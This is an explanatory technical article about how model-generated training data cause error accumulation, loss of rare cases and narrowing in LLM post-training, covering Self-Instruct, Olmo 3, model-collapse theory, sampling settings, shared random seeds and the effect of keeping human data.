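# Error accumulation and narrowing of coverage in model-generated training data for LLM post-training

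## How language models come to write training data for other models

In language model training, synthetic data are examples that a language model wrote wholly or in part. Developers turned to them in the early 2020s, mainly because human-written examples are slow and expensive to produce. In the openly documented recipe described below, models wrote almost all the answers used to train the new assistant. A model trained on such text can pick up its mistakes, and gets no practice on subjects that the text leaves out. If that model then writes training data, the next model may inherit both problems in a worse form.

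### Pretraining and post-training

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. In pretraining, developers run trillions of tokens through the model, mostly from web pages, documents and code, and adjust its internal numbers (its weights) to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given a question about the capital of Peru, a base model may well continue with more quiz questions instead of answering, since lists of questions are common on the web.

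Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on pairs of instructions and answers. One pair might be the instruction "Put this sentence into the past tense: She walks home" and the answer "She walked home". The training method is still next-token prediction, usually applied only to the answer. The model learns to imitate the answers, whether or not they are right.

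Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one better than the other. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no ready-made answers because the model writes several attempts at a task itself. A verifier, which can be a test, a program, another model or a person, scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

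According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), RL on tasks with checkable or rubric-graded answers is now a standard stage of post-training. NVIDIA's post-training in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) consisted of SFT, RL in many task environments at once, and RL from human feedback, in which the score depends on people's preferences.

A model can supply any part of this material. People may write the instructions and a model the answers, or the other way round, and a model may also do the scoring. The tasks and environments can be artificial too. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (December 2026) describes a research agent trained entirely in simulated search environments with automatically generated tasks.

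### Self-Instruct

Much of this practice goes back to a method that Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, tried on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters and no instruction training. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with one instruction and one worked example. These formed the initial pool. The rest of the procedure needed almost no human labour:

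1. The program drew eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two from GPT-3's earlier output, and prompted GPT-3 to add new ones.
2. GPT-3 sorted the new instructions into classification tasks, which have a small set of possible answers, and all others. The prompt for this step held 31 sorted examples.
3. For most tasks GPT-3 wrote an input and then an answer. For classification tasks it wrote the answer first and then an input to match. The usual order had given lopsided data: for a task about detecting grammatical errors, GPT-3 mostly produced correct sentences.
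4. A filter threw out near-copies of existing instructions, instructions about images or graphs, duplicate examples, and examples with the same input but different answers.
5. The surviving instructions joined the pool, and the cycle began again. At the end the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the collected data.

The filter against near-copies used ROUGE-L, a score between 0 and 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A new instruction entered the pool only if it scored below 0.7 against every existing one. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a poem about the moon" share five of their six words in order, which gives 0.83, so the filter would reject the second. "Compose some verses on the ocean" shares only "the" with the first and scores 0.17, so it would pass, although the task is the same. The filter therefore catches repeated wording much better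 than repeated subjects.

The process yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers checked 200 randomly chosen instructions with one example each, and judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, 79% of the inputs were appropriate, and 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. Only 54% of the examples were sound in every part, and the fault was most often in the answer. The 54% figure is rough, because a sample of 200 leaves a margin of about seven points either way and only one person judged the examples.

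Training on these data still raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score against reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100 on 119 tasks that were not in the training data. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations, scored 40.8. Before tuning, GPT-3 had mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text that did not stop where an answer should. Much of the gain probably came from learning the form of an answer, which a model can learn quite well from incorrect answers. Wang and colleagues explain the gain similarly, noting that most of the faulty examples had the right format or were partly correct.

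The errors did make the trained model worse. When the researchers kept the instructions and inputs but took new answers from a stronger version of InstructGPT, the resulting model did 10% better in human ratings. Adding more of the original data brought little improvement beyond about 16,000 instructions. The researchers suspected, but did not measure, that the gains would be concentrated on kinds of task that are common in pretraining text, leaving the model brittle on unusual requests.

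### Distillation, self-training and chains of releases

Self-Instruct runs in a loop, but only the pool of tasks changes from pass to pass. GPT-3 stayed the same while it wrote the data, and the fine-tuning happened once. If a round is one cycle of generating data and training the next model on them, Self-Instruct is a single round. Many results about synthetic data hold only for certain sequences of rounds, so it matters which model wrote the data that each model was trained on.

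In one-time distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) writes a single round of training data for another model (the student). Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford University, is a well-known example. According to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), its developers generated the questions with Self-Instruct and took the answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The student's output is never used to train the teacher, so predictions about what happens after many rounds do not apply directly. Research on how narrow a single batch of generated data is, and on how faithfully a student copies mistakes, does apply.

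Repeated self-training means training a model on its own output over several rounds. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used two rounds. Unusually, the model wrote only the instructions, and existing human-written web documents served as the answers. The model then selected the best pairs for the next round of fine-tuning. RL is similar, since the model learns from its own recent attempts. The theory of model collapse, meaning the loss of variety through repeated training on model output, applies most directly to self-training without outside data. Research on repeated self-training also includes experiments on whether opinions grow stronger over rounds and on training with checked answers.

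In a third pattern, developers use one released model to write training data for the next. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used their previous model, OLMo 2, to write exercises about long documents for its successor. The data can also come from another company's models. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes training on an instruction dataset that NVIDIA had generated with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Those models' licences still bind anyone who distributes a model trained on the data. NVIDIA has continued to publish such datasets, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists new collections for both SFT and RL.

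In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document that sets out the values and behaviour it wants from them. According to the announcement, Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of synthetic data: material for learning the document, conversations to which it might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can use all of these to train future versions of Claude. The announcement does not give quantities. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its contributors, so the document is itself partly a product of earlier models.

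Chains of model releases resemble self-training, but each step also adds fresh human text, output from unrelated models, and new filters. Studies that keep human data in the training mix are therefore the best guide to these chains. Experiments that train each model only on its predecessor's output are closer to a worst case.

### A current recipe: Olmo 3

Olmo 3 comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its models together with their training data and code. Much stronger models exist at the end of 2026, but outsiders can inspect this one's data closely enough to count who wrote what. The version that reasons at length before answering, Olmo 3 Think, went through these stages:

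| Stage | Amount of data | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens | Mainly people: web pages, scientific papers, code |
| Midtraining, on selected data | 100 billion tokens | About 57.5% from sources labelled synthetic |
| Long-context extension | 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size | 66% from the midtraining mix; about 16% papers with inserted exercises by OLMo 2 |
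| SFT | About 2.3 million examples | Instructions from people and models; reasoning and answers from models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 |
| DPO | 200,000 instructions | Better answers from Qwen3 32B, worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B |
| RL | About 105,000 tasks | Answers from the model in training; scores from programs and a model judge |

The 57.5% is the total share of the midtraining sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic. This broad label includes human-written web pages and code that a model rewrote, as well as Flan, 5% of the mix, which largely recasts older human-made datasets as instructions. The labelled material makes up only 1 or 2% of all tokens used before post-training. In post-training, by contrast, models wrote practically every answer.

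A dataset can contain many more examples than distinct problems. The largest SFT source has 752,997 mathematics examples, but the developers kept up to 16 different answers to each problem, so it contains around 47,000 distinct problems. For one large set of programming tasks, QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 answers to each task, and the developers kept those that passed tests written by another model, GPT-4.1.

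A result from the DPO stage shows that good answers do not always make good training data. On ten benchmarks, Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 and a development version of Olmo 3 averaged 70.3 after SFT. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the Olmo model's average to 64.5. Using DPO instead, with the same answers as the better half of each pair and Qwen3 0.6B's answers as the worse half, raised the average to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the Olmo model gained nothing by imitating Qwen3 32B's answers because they were weaker than the data it had already learned from, but that it could still learn from the contrast between better and worse answers.

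Other groups now reuse the recipe. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers post-trained their own models on the 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs used for the version of Olmo 3 without long reasoning. Training may not stay divided into stages, though. In *It's All Training* (2026), a team from the company PleIAs and several universities generated almost 80 billion tokens from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, including instructions and reasoning, and trained small models on them in a single stage.

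### Perplexity, temperature and pass@k

Studies of synthetic data rely on a few technical quantities. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the i-th of N tokens the probability p_i, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, so it depends on both. A model that gives each token in the text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower values mean better prediction. Bland, repetitive writing has low perplexity, so a low value doesn't prove that the text is good.

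Sampling temperature controls how closely a model sticks to its most probable choices. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then scales the results to add up to 1. If two possible continuations have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the model picks the second one time in five at temperature 1. At 0.5, the probabilities are squared before scaling, and the second falls to about 6%. Near zero, the model almost never picks it. Data generated at a low temperature therefore contain fewer unusual choices than the model could have made. Ettinger and colleagues sampled at 1.0 during RL and at 0.6 when they tested the finished models.

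For tasks with checkable answers, pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with 32 attempts the first stays at 50% while the second gets close to 100%. A model that has lost alternative ways of solving problems can therefore keep a good pass@1 while its pass@32 falls. Less varied output does not always lower pass@32, however. Olmo 3's choice of tokens was less varied after DPO than after SFT, yet its pass@k on competition mathematics was higher for k up to 32.

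### Error accumulation, narrowing and drift

Synthetic data can go wrong in several distinct ways at once. In a hypothetical case, a model writes questions and answers to train a tax assistant, and the assistant later writes the training data for its successor.

Error accumulation is the growth in the share or size of mistakes as each round of training inherits the previous round's mistakes and adds its own. Suppose the first model gives a filing deadline that is a month late. The assistant trained on its output learns the wrong date, then uses it to calculate late-payment penalties in the data it writes. The next model learns both errors. If each round made 5% of the still-correct answers wrong and no errors were corrected, about 14% of answers would be wrong after three rounds.

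Narrowing is a loss of coverage, meaning that the data represent less of what the assistant will have to handle. For example, the data may include no questions from people who live in one country and work in another. The assistant is then unprepared for those people, even if every answer in the data is correct. The PleIAs team found that a single large model, prompted with rotating instructions, produced only a small range of phrasings and formats. They also saw that a model learns always to answer if every question in the data has a confident answer, so they made 20% of the question-answer examples call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge.

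Drift is a systematic shift in the data over rounds, away from the mix of tasks and good answers that the assistant is meant to learn. Suppose one answer in ten should recommend seeing an accountant. The first model recommends it in two out of ten, the assistant in four, and its successor in seven. Every answer may be true, and every kind of taxpayer may still appear. Fact-checking would correct the filing deadline, but it would not catch this shift or supply the missing questions from people who work across a border.

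## How repeated sampling removes rare cases

The tax assistant can lose coverage of cases involving cross-border workers even when the model that writes its training data has no faults. That model writes a finite number of examples, so some rare cases will be missing by chance, and the next model learns only from the examples it gets.

### A model that copies frequencies

Suppose that one tax question in 1,000 is about working across a border, and that the first model writes such questions at exactly this rate. It produces 2,000 questions. Each has a 0.999 probability of being about something else, so the probability that none of them is about working across a border is 0.999^2000, or about 13.5%.

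Suppose the next model is a pure copier, which writes each kind of question exactly as often as it occurred in the training data. If the case was missing from that data, its frequency in the new model is zero, so further sampling will never produce it. The same is true of every later model, as long as each one trains only on its predecessor's output.

Even if the case survives, its frequency usually changes. About 27% of the time, the 2,000 questions contain one example instead of the expected two. The copier then writes such questions half as often as it should, and the chance of losing the case in the next round rises to 37%. In other runs the case becomes too common. Its average frequency across many runs stays at 1 in 1,000, but a growing share of those runs lose it permanently.

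Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how quickly this happens. If the first generated dataset should contain λ examples of a rare case, the chance that the case is gone after t rounds is close to

exp(−λ × g_t), where g_1 = 1 and g_(t+1) = 1 − exp(−g_t).

For the cross-border questions, with λ = 2, this gives a 13.5% chance of disappearing within one round, 28% within two, 54% within five and 71% within ten. A case with 20 expected examples has about a 3% chance of disappearing within ten rounds. The number of rounds needed to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred at the start, so common words are likely to survive for many rounds.

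Suresh and colleagues also simulated the process on Wikipedia text with n-gram models, which predict each token by counting which tokens followed the same few tokens earlier in the text. Each round generated a million tokens. The number of distinct tokens still in use stayed close to the formula's prediction, even for models that use several preceding tokens, a case the derivation does not cover.

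### The chance that two draws differ

A simple measure of overall variety is the probability H that two questions drawn at random from a model are of different kinds. If kind i has frequency p_i, then H = 1 − Σ p_i².

Drawing a question from the copier amounts to picking one of its n training examples at random. Two picks land on the same example with probability 1/n, and then the questions are certainly of the same kind. Otherwise they land on two separate examples. The previous model wrote those independently, so they differ with that model's own probability H. On average, then,

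H after the round = (1 − 1/n) × H before it,

and after t rounds the average is (1 − 1/n)^t times the original value.

Biologists use the same calculation for genetic drift, the loss of gene variants in a small population by chance alone. In their version, the Wright-Fisher model, each generation is a random sample of the one before. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applied it to chains of models and confirmed the formula in simulation to within 0.5%. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, shows that H halves in 2N log 2 generations for N individuals with two copies of each gene. For a model with n training examples, H halves in 0.69n rounds.

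With 2,000 examples per round, H therefore takes nearly 1,400 rounds to halve. After ten rounds it has dropped by only half a percent, but the cross-border questions have probably disappeared. H depends mostly on the common cases, so it barely changes when rare ones disappear and is little use as a warning.

### The Gaussian case

The same thing happens to continuous quantities, such as the length of an answer. Suppose a model describes answer lengths by a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Each round draws n lengths from the current Gaussian, estimates its mean and variance from them, and uses these estimates for the next Gaussian.

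The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The sampled values are usually closer to this mean than to the true mean, so the distances are slightly too small. On average, the estimate is (1 − 1/n) times the true variance, the same factor as for H.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias, and the expected variance then stays constant from round to round. But in almost every run the variance still tends to zero. Each round multiplies it by a random factor whose average is 1, and products of such factors tend to shrink. For example, the factors 1.5 and 0.5 average 1, but applying both leaves 0.75 of the starting value. In the Gaussian case, the factor is a chi-squared variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by n − 1, and its logarithm averages about −1/(n − 1). With 100 samples per round, a typical run has a little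 over a third of its variance left after 100 rounds. The average across runs stays constant because the variance grows very large in a few of them.

The mean also shifts by a random amount each round. The shifts get smaller as the variance shrinks, so the mean eventually settles somewhere other than where it began. The tax assistant would end up giving answers of nearly identical length, and that length would be determined by chance. Suresh and colleagues showed that the time this takes grows roughly in proportion to n. Ott (2025) proved in a master's thesis, *Context Collapse*, that the collapse happens with probability 1 unless the amount of data grows fast enough or earlier data stay in the training set.

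### What a neural network changes

A neural network gives some probability to almost any text, including text that was not in its training data, because it uses the same weights for many related cases rather than keeping a separate count for each. A network trained on questions about commuting and about foreign pensions may well generate one about cross-border commuting. Also, when each round starts from the original base model, as in several of the experiments below, the network still has whatever it learned about the case in pretraining. A case that drops out of one dataset can therefore come back in the next.

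How much this helps depends on the network. Gilestro ran small trained networks through the same loop as the copier. Two sequence generators assigned some probability to items absent from their training data. They lost variety more slowly than the copier but kept producing items that were not in the real data. An image generator instead favoured its most common kinds of image. When trained only on its own output, it went from thirty kinds to one within fifteen rounds.

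Counting the surviving cases can hide damage in a network of the first sort, since every case may still occur but in the wrong proportions. Counts can also mislead by including items that don't belong to the rare category, as Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) found in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. They trained chains of image generators on pictures of clothing and accessories, with bags as the rare category. Each round's data mixed fresh real pictures with the previous model's output, some of which had added noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had caused the classifier to label other items as bags and had moved actual bags away from their usual shape. A count of cross-border tax questions could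 go wrong in the same way if it included ordinary questions that happen to mention another country.

### The Nature study of model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought the term "model collapse" into wide use. The term refers to decay over rounds of training, in which each model's output pollutes the next model's training data. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tail, the many cases that are each rare, as when the cross-border questions disappear. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variance, as when all answers have the same length.

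According to the paper, three kinds of error cause the process. The first comes from finite samples, as in the calculations above, and vanishes as the sample size grows without limit. The second comes from models that cannot represent the data. For example, a single Gaussian fitted to data with two separate peaks puts a lot of probability in the empty space between them, however many samples there are. On its own, this error does damage only in the first round, because later rounds fit a Gaussian to data from another Gaussian, which it can represent exactly. The third comes from the optimization method or the training objective, which can lead to the wrong result even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. In practice the errors interact, since a more flexible model may better fit either the true distribution or the noise from the previous round.

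The mathematical part proves that a copier eventually produces only one case forever, and that the variance in the Gaussian example tends to zero even with the unbiased estimate. Both proofs assume that each round uses only the newest model's output. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixes a misprint in the published formula for this assumption.

The language experiment used OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model that was already very small in 2024, and wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity on held-out text from 115 to 34. The fine-tuned model then generated a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block in the training text, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size for training the next model. The researchers repeated this cycle for nine rounds and ran each experiment five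 times.

One version of the experiment used five passes over the data per round and kept none of the original text. The paper reports a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, since the model trained on the original text scored 34, though the wording could also describe a rise from 20 to 28. On either reading, the later models remained much better than the untuned one. The other version included a random 10% of the original text in every round, and performance fell only slightly. It also used ten passes instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping original text.

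Average perplexity hides two opposite changes. The researchers used the first fine-tuned model to score the text from each round. This model assigned high probability to more and more of the text, a sign of narrowing. But it also assigned extremely low probability to a growing amount, which the researchers interpret as accumulated error. In one example, the first model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with churches and some confused dates. The continuation was a list of languages after five rounds, and a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours after nine.

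The researchers thought repeated phrases might be causing the decline, so they penalized repetition. Perplexity doubled, and the models were no less prone to collapse.

The experiment is a poor test of the sampling calculation, though, because it generated text by beam search. This method keeps several candidate continuations (here five), extends them step by step and returns the most probable one it finds. It therefore rarely returns unusual continuations, even if the model assigns them the right probability. Coverage would narrow even with an unlimited number of training blocks.

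### Low temperature, top-p and the cut tail

Most generated training data come from random sampling, but developers often adjust the probabilities first. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities total at least p, and discards the rest. If five candidates have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%, then p = 0.9 keeps the first three and removes the last two. The removed tokens cannot appear at that point in any generated text, however many texts are generated.

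A low temperature makes rare choices rarer without excluding them. Suppose one token determines whether a question will be about cross-border work, and the model gives that token a probability of 1 in 1,000 against a single alternative. At temperature 0.7, the probability falls to about 1 in 19,000. If the next model learns this rate exactly and also samples at 0.7, it falls to about 1 in 1.3 million. A bigger sample protected the rare case in the copier example, where the average frequency never changed, but it hardly helps here because the frequency falls every round.

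Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, studied how a shortened tail changes scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as its training data grow. Their simplest theory assumes that the i-th most common case has a frequency proportional to i^(−β), with β greater than 1. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern. The learner answers a question about a case correctly if and only if that case appeared in its training data.

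With n real examples, the learner mostly lacks the cases rarer than about 1 in n. Their combined share of all questions shrinks like n^(−c), where c = 1 − 1/β, and this is the ordinary scaling law. If the examples come from a generator that only produces the k most common cases, the error is roughly proportional to

n^(−c) + k^(−(β−1)).

The second term does not depend on n, so the error stops falling. For β = 1.5 and k = 1,000, the missing cases make up about 2.4% of real questions, and the learner will always get those wrong. Generating more data stops helping at around 30,000 examples.

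A generator can have such a cutoff without any top-p setting. If it learned from m examples, it will have missed most cases rarer than 1 in m, which corresponds to a cutoff near rank m^(1/β). Dohmatob and colleagues add an error term of m^(−c) for each round, so the extra error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This may be too pessimistic when sampling is the only source of loss. According to the formula from Suresh and colleagues, losses slow over time because the cases that survive several rounds tend to have many copies by then.

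The theory also covers two remedies. The first is to mix in a small share of real examples, which eventually makes the error fall again, but only after a long plateau. In the example above, with 2% real data, the plateau would last until about 1.6 million examples. Developers could instead collect real examples of rare cases only. This restores the scaling law if the collection starts right where the generator's range ends. If it covers only much rarer cases, the gap remains and the error hardly improves.

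Two experiments broadly support this account. In the first, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Such models master new divisors in sudden jumps during training, but when trained on data from an earlier model, the network never learned some of the divisors that it mastered with correct data. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text and then on generated continuations, sampled with top-p 0.9 and temperature 0.9. The first generated dataset was still useful for training, but the second was much less so. Replacing 2% of the generated data with original text reduced the loss considerably. Because top-p, temperature and finite data all acted together, the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

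### Vocabulary, syntax and meaning

These calculations treat cases as items on a list, but texts can become alike in several ways. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured three of these ways over six rounds. They used OPT-350M, a larger model from the same family as the one in the Nature study, to write news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. The first model learned from human texts. Each later one started from the same base model and learned only from its predecessor's output.

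In the table below, lexical diversity is the percentage of three-word sequences that are unique. Syntactic diversity is the average difference between the grammatical structures of sentences, and semantic diversity is the average distance between numerical representations of their meaning. Higher values mean more variety.

| Task | Text | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Human | 81.1 | 3.17 | 46.6 |
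| | Round 1 | 68.5 | 1.65 | 47.2 |
| | Round 6 | 49.2 | 0.82 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | Human | 75.0 | 4.52 | 40.4 |
| | Round 1 | 48.3 | 3.80 | 39.4 |
| | Round 6 | 29.5 | 4.10 | 37.1 |
| Stories | Human | 70.6 | 4.84 | 43.7 |
| | Round 1 | 44.2 | 4.23 | 41.4 |
| | Round 6 | 38.6 | 1.96 | 42.5 |

Vocabulary narrowed in all three tasks, and the syntax of stories lost more than half its variety between rounds 1 and 6. Variety of meaning barely changed by this measure. Guo and colleagues observed that the later texts still covered varied subjects but their sentences fitted together less well. The syntax of the abstracts became more varied than that of human abstracts by round 3, at 4.94, before declining.

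The drop between the human texts and round 1 cannot come from training on generated text, since the first model had seen only human examples. On the lexical measure, stories fell 26 points in this first step and fewer than 6 over the next five rounds. News summaries and abstracts each lost about 19 points after round 1, more than three times as much as stories. The paper nevertheless describes the decline as fastest for stories, which was true for syntax. Sampling settings may explain part of the lexical difference. The researchers used top-p 0.1 and temperature 0.3 for the news summaries but 0.9 and 0.7 for the stories, so in every round the summaries were far less likely to include rare words.

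Some common features became even more frequent. For example, real abstracts in computational linguistics often include a link to code or data, and after a few rounds the model was adding several invented links to a single abstract.

On the story task, Guo and colleagues also tried adding a previously unused tenth of the human stories in each round, which slowed the decline only slightly. Discarding the 20% of generated texts that scored lowest for grammatical acceptability made the decline worse, probably because unusual sentences tend to score badly.

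### Shared random draws

With thousands of samples per round, the copier takes hundreds of rounds to lose overall variety, but some experiments have found models repeating the same phrases within ten rounds. Beam search and low temperatures explain part of this difference. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found another cause in the software that generates the text.

The calculations assume that every sample is an independent draw. Liu and Han studied vLLM, a program for running language models. To choose a token, it gives every token in the vocabulary a random number and picks the one with the highest ratio of probability to random number, so a token with a very small random number is likely to be chosen. Users can set a seed, a starting value that makes the random numbers repeatable. If they set one seed for a whole batch, the samples are no longer independent, because every text in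 the batch gets the same random numbers at the same position. A token with a very small random number at the twelfth position then appears there in many unrelated texts. Each text is still a correct sample on its own, so inspecting one text will not reveal the fault.

If the next round uses the same seed, the same tokens are lucky again, and by then fine-tuning has made them more probable. To separate the two effects, Liu and Han varied whether the texts in a batch shared a seed and whether the seeds returned in the next round. In each round a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a filter kept 2,100 of the texts, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on them. For StableLM-2-1.6B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, the share of unique four-word sequences changed as follows:

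| Seeds | Before training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole batch, same every round | 0.981 | 0.152 |
| One for the whole batch, new every round | 0.981 | 0.955 |
| One per text, same every round | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| One per text, new every round | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The rapid loss required both sharing a seed within a batch and reusing it across rounds. It appeared in seven models, whose scores fell to between 0.045 and 0.38, while separate seeds kept all seven at 0.98 or above. Using a new shared seed every round mostly prevented the loss, but in two of the three chains that ran for eight rounds, one phrase still spread, to 15% of the texts in one chain and 30% in the other. In the paper's simplified model, the variance of a rare token's frequency is about a thousand times larger with one shared draw than with 2,100 independent draws. In the formulas above, a batch with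 a shared seed therefore counts as a much smaller sample than its number of texts suggests.

Changing the seeds afterwards does not fully undo the damage. When Liu and Han gave every text its own seed but kept the StableLM model from the third round of the repeated-seed chain, the share of unique sequences rose from 15% to 82%. However, 46% of the new texts still began with the phrase that had filled every text under the shared seed.

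Self-training degraded all eight models tested, even with independent draws. Five drifted slowly, with perplexity rising by between a third and about 100% over three rounds. The other three became incoherent. One of them, Granite-3.3-2B, produced long runs of symbols in 93% of its texts, but its diversity score stayed close to 1 because nearly all its four-word sequences were unique. Temperature also mattered. At 0.7, the two models tested showed no rapid loss, even with a repeated shared seed.

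At least one published study used seeds in this way. Liu and Han examined data that Kazdan and colleagues had released from a 2025 experiment with Gemma-2-27B, and found that in one round three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared between 54 and 60 times. They did not establish how much this affected the study's results or check which other reports of rapid collapse used a repeated seed. A repeated seed is unlikely to explain the decline in the Nature study, because standard beam search makes no random draws.

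## What changes when human data are kept

Most of the declines described so far happened in chains where each model trained only on the newest output, a regime researchers call "replace". Developers rarely work this way. Old books and web pages stay available after a new model comes out, and a team that generates new examples usually adds them to the ones it has. In this second regime, called "accumulate", each model trains on the original data plus the output of every earlier round. Whether errors still build up depends on how much original data stay in the mix and what is wrong with the generated data.

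### Linear regression over many rounds

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two regimes using linear regression, which is simple enough to solve exactly. It predicts a number y as a weighted sum of d input values. The original data are T examples in which y follows the true weights plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights by least squares, which minimizes the total squared error. It then generates new values of y for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, and the next model learns from those.

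Let E₁ be the first model's average squared error on new inputs, not counting the noise. It equals σ²d/(T − d − 1). After n rounds the error is

- under replace: E₁ × n
- under accumulate: E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

If each round's data replace the previous round's, every round adds an independent error of size E₁ to the errors the model has inherited. If the data accumulate instead, the data added in round i make up only 1/i of that round's training set, so their noise moves the weights only 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The 1/i² factors never sum to more than π²/6, or about 1.645, however many rounds there are.

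With d = 10, T = 111 and σ² = 1, the first model's error is 0.1. The fifth model's error depends on its training data as follows:

| Training data for the fifth model | Error | Multiple of E₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 111 examples from the fourth model | 0.500 | 5.00 |
| 555 examples from the fourth model | 0.228 | 2.28 |
| 111 original examples and 444 from the four earlier models | 0.146 | 1.46 |
| 555 original examples | 0.018 | 0.18 |

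The second row assumes that the wholly synthetic dataset grew by 111 examples each round. The added examples slow the growth of the error, but the error still has no upper limit. Accumulation keeps the error below a limit, though the fifth model is still worse than the first, and its error is about eight times that of a model trained on the same number of original examples.

The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, that every round reuses the same inputs, and that the generator's errors come only from random noise. Under other assumptions, replacement can do more damage. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives exponential growth in error when there are too few real data.

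Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Test loss, the logarithm of perplexity, rose over the rounds when new data replaced the old, and stayed level or fell when data accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment tested the value of keeping the original data rather than human data specifically.

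Image generators trained on photographs of faces did less well, and their error rose slowly even when generated images were added to the original photographs instead of replacing them. The later images still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories.

### Three regimes and a fixed training budget

Under accumulation, each round takes more compute because the training set keeps growing. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore added a third regime in *Collapse or Thrive?*, accumulate-subsample, which keeps all the data but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. They compared replace and accumulate in three settings from the research on collapse: fitting Gaussians, kernel density estimation (which builds a smooth curve by placing a small bump on each data point), and SFT of language models.

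In the Gaussian case, with n new samples per round, the average variance under accumulate settles at

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

times its original value. For n = 100 this is 98.4%, against little more than a third in a typical chain after 100 rounds of replacement. Even with 10 samples per round, accumulation preserves 84%.

For SFT, the researchers used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and treated NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 instruction data as the real data. Each round generated about 12,500 examples. Test loss rose substantially under replace and stayed close to its starting level under accumulate, although only a tenth of the accumulated data was original by the tenth round. For one run of the smallest model, the model cards on Hugging Face list a loss of 1.1082 in round 3 and 1.1103 in round 4, which is a rise in perplexity from 3.03 to 3.04.

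The contrast may be overstated for the largest model. Liu and Han found a repeated seed in this group's Gemma 2 27B data, and that repetition could speed up the decline in the replace setting.

Accumulate-subsample gave results between those of the other two regimes in all five settings where the researchers tried it, including linear regression and pretraining on TinyStories. Test loss usually levelled off, but at a higher value than under full accumulation. Of the three regimes, this one is probably the closest to post-training on a fixed budget.

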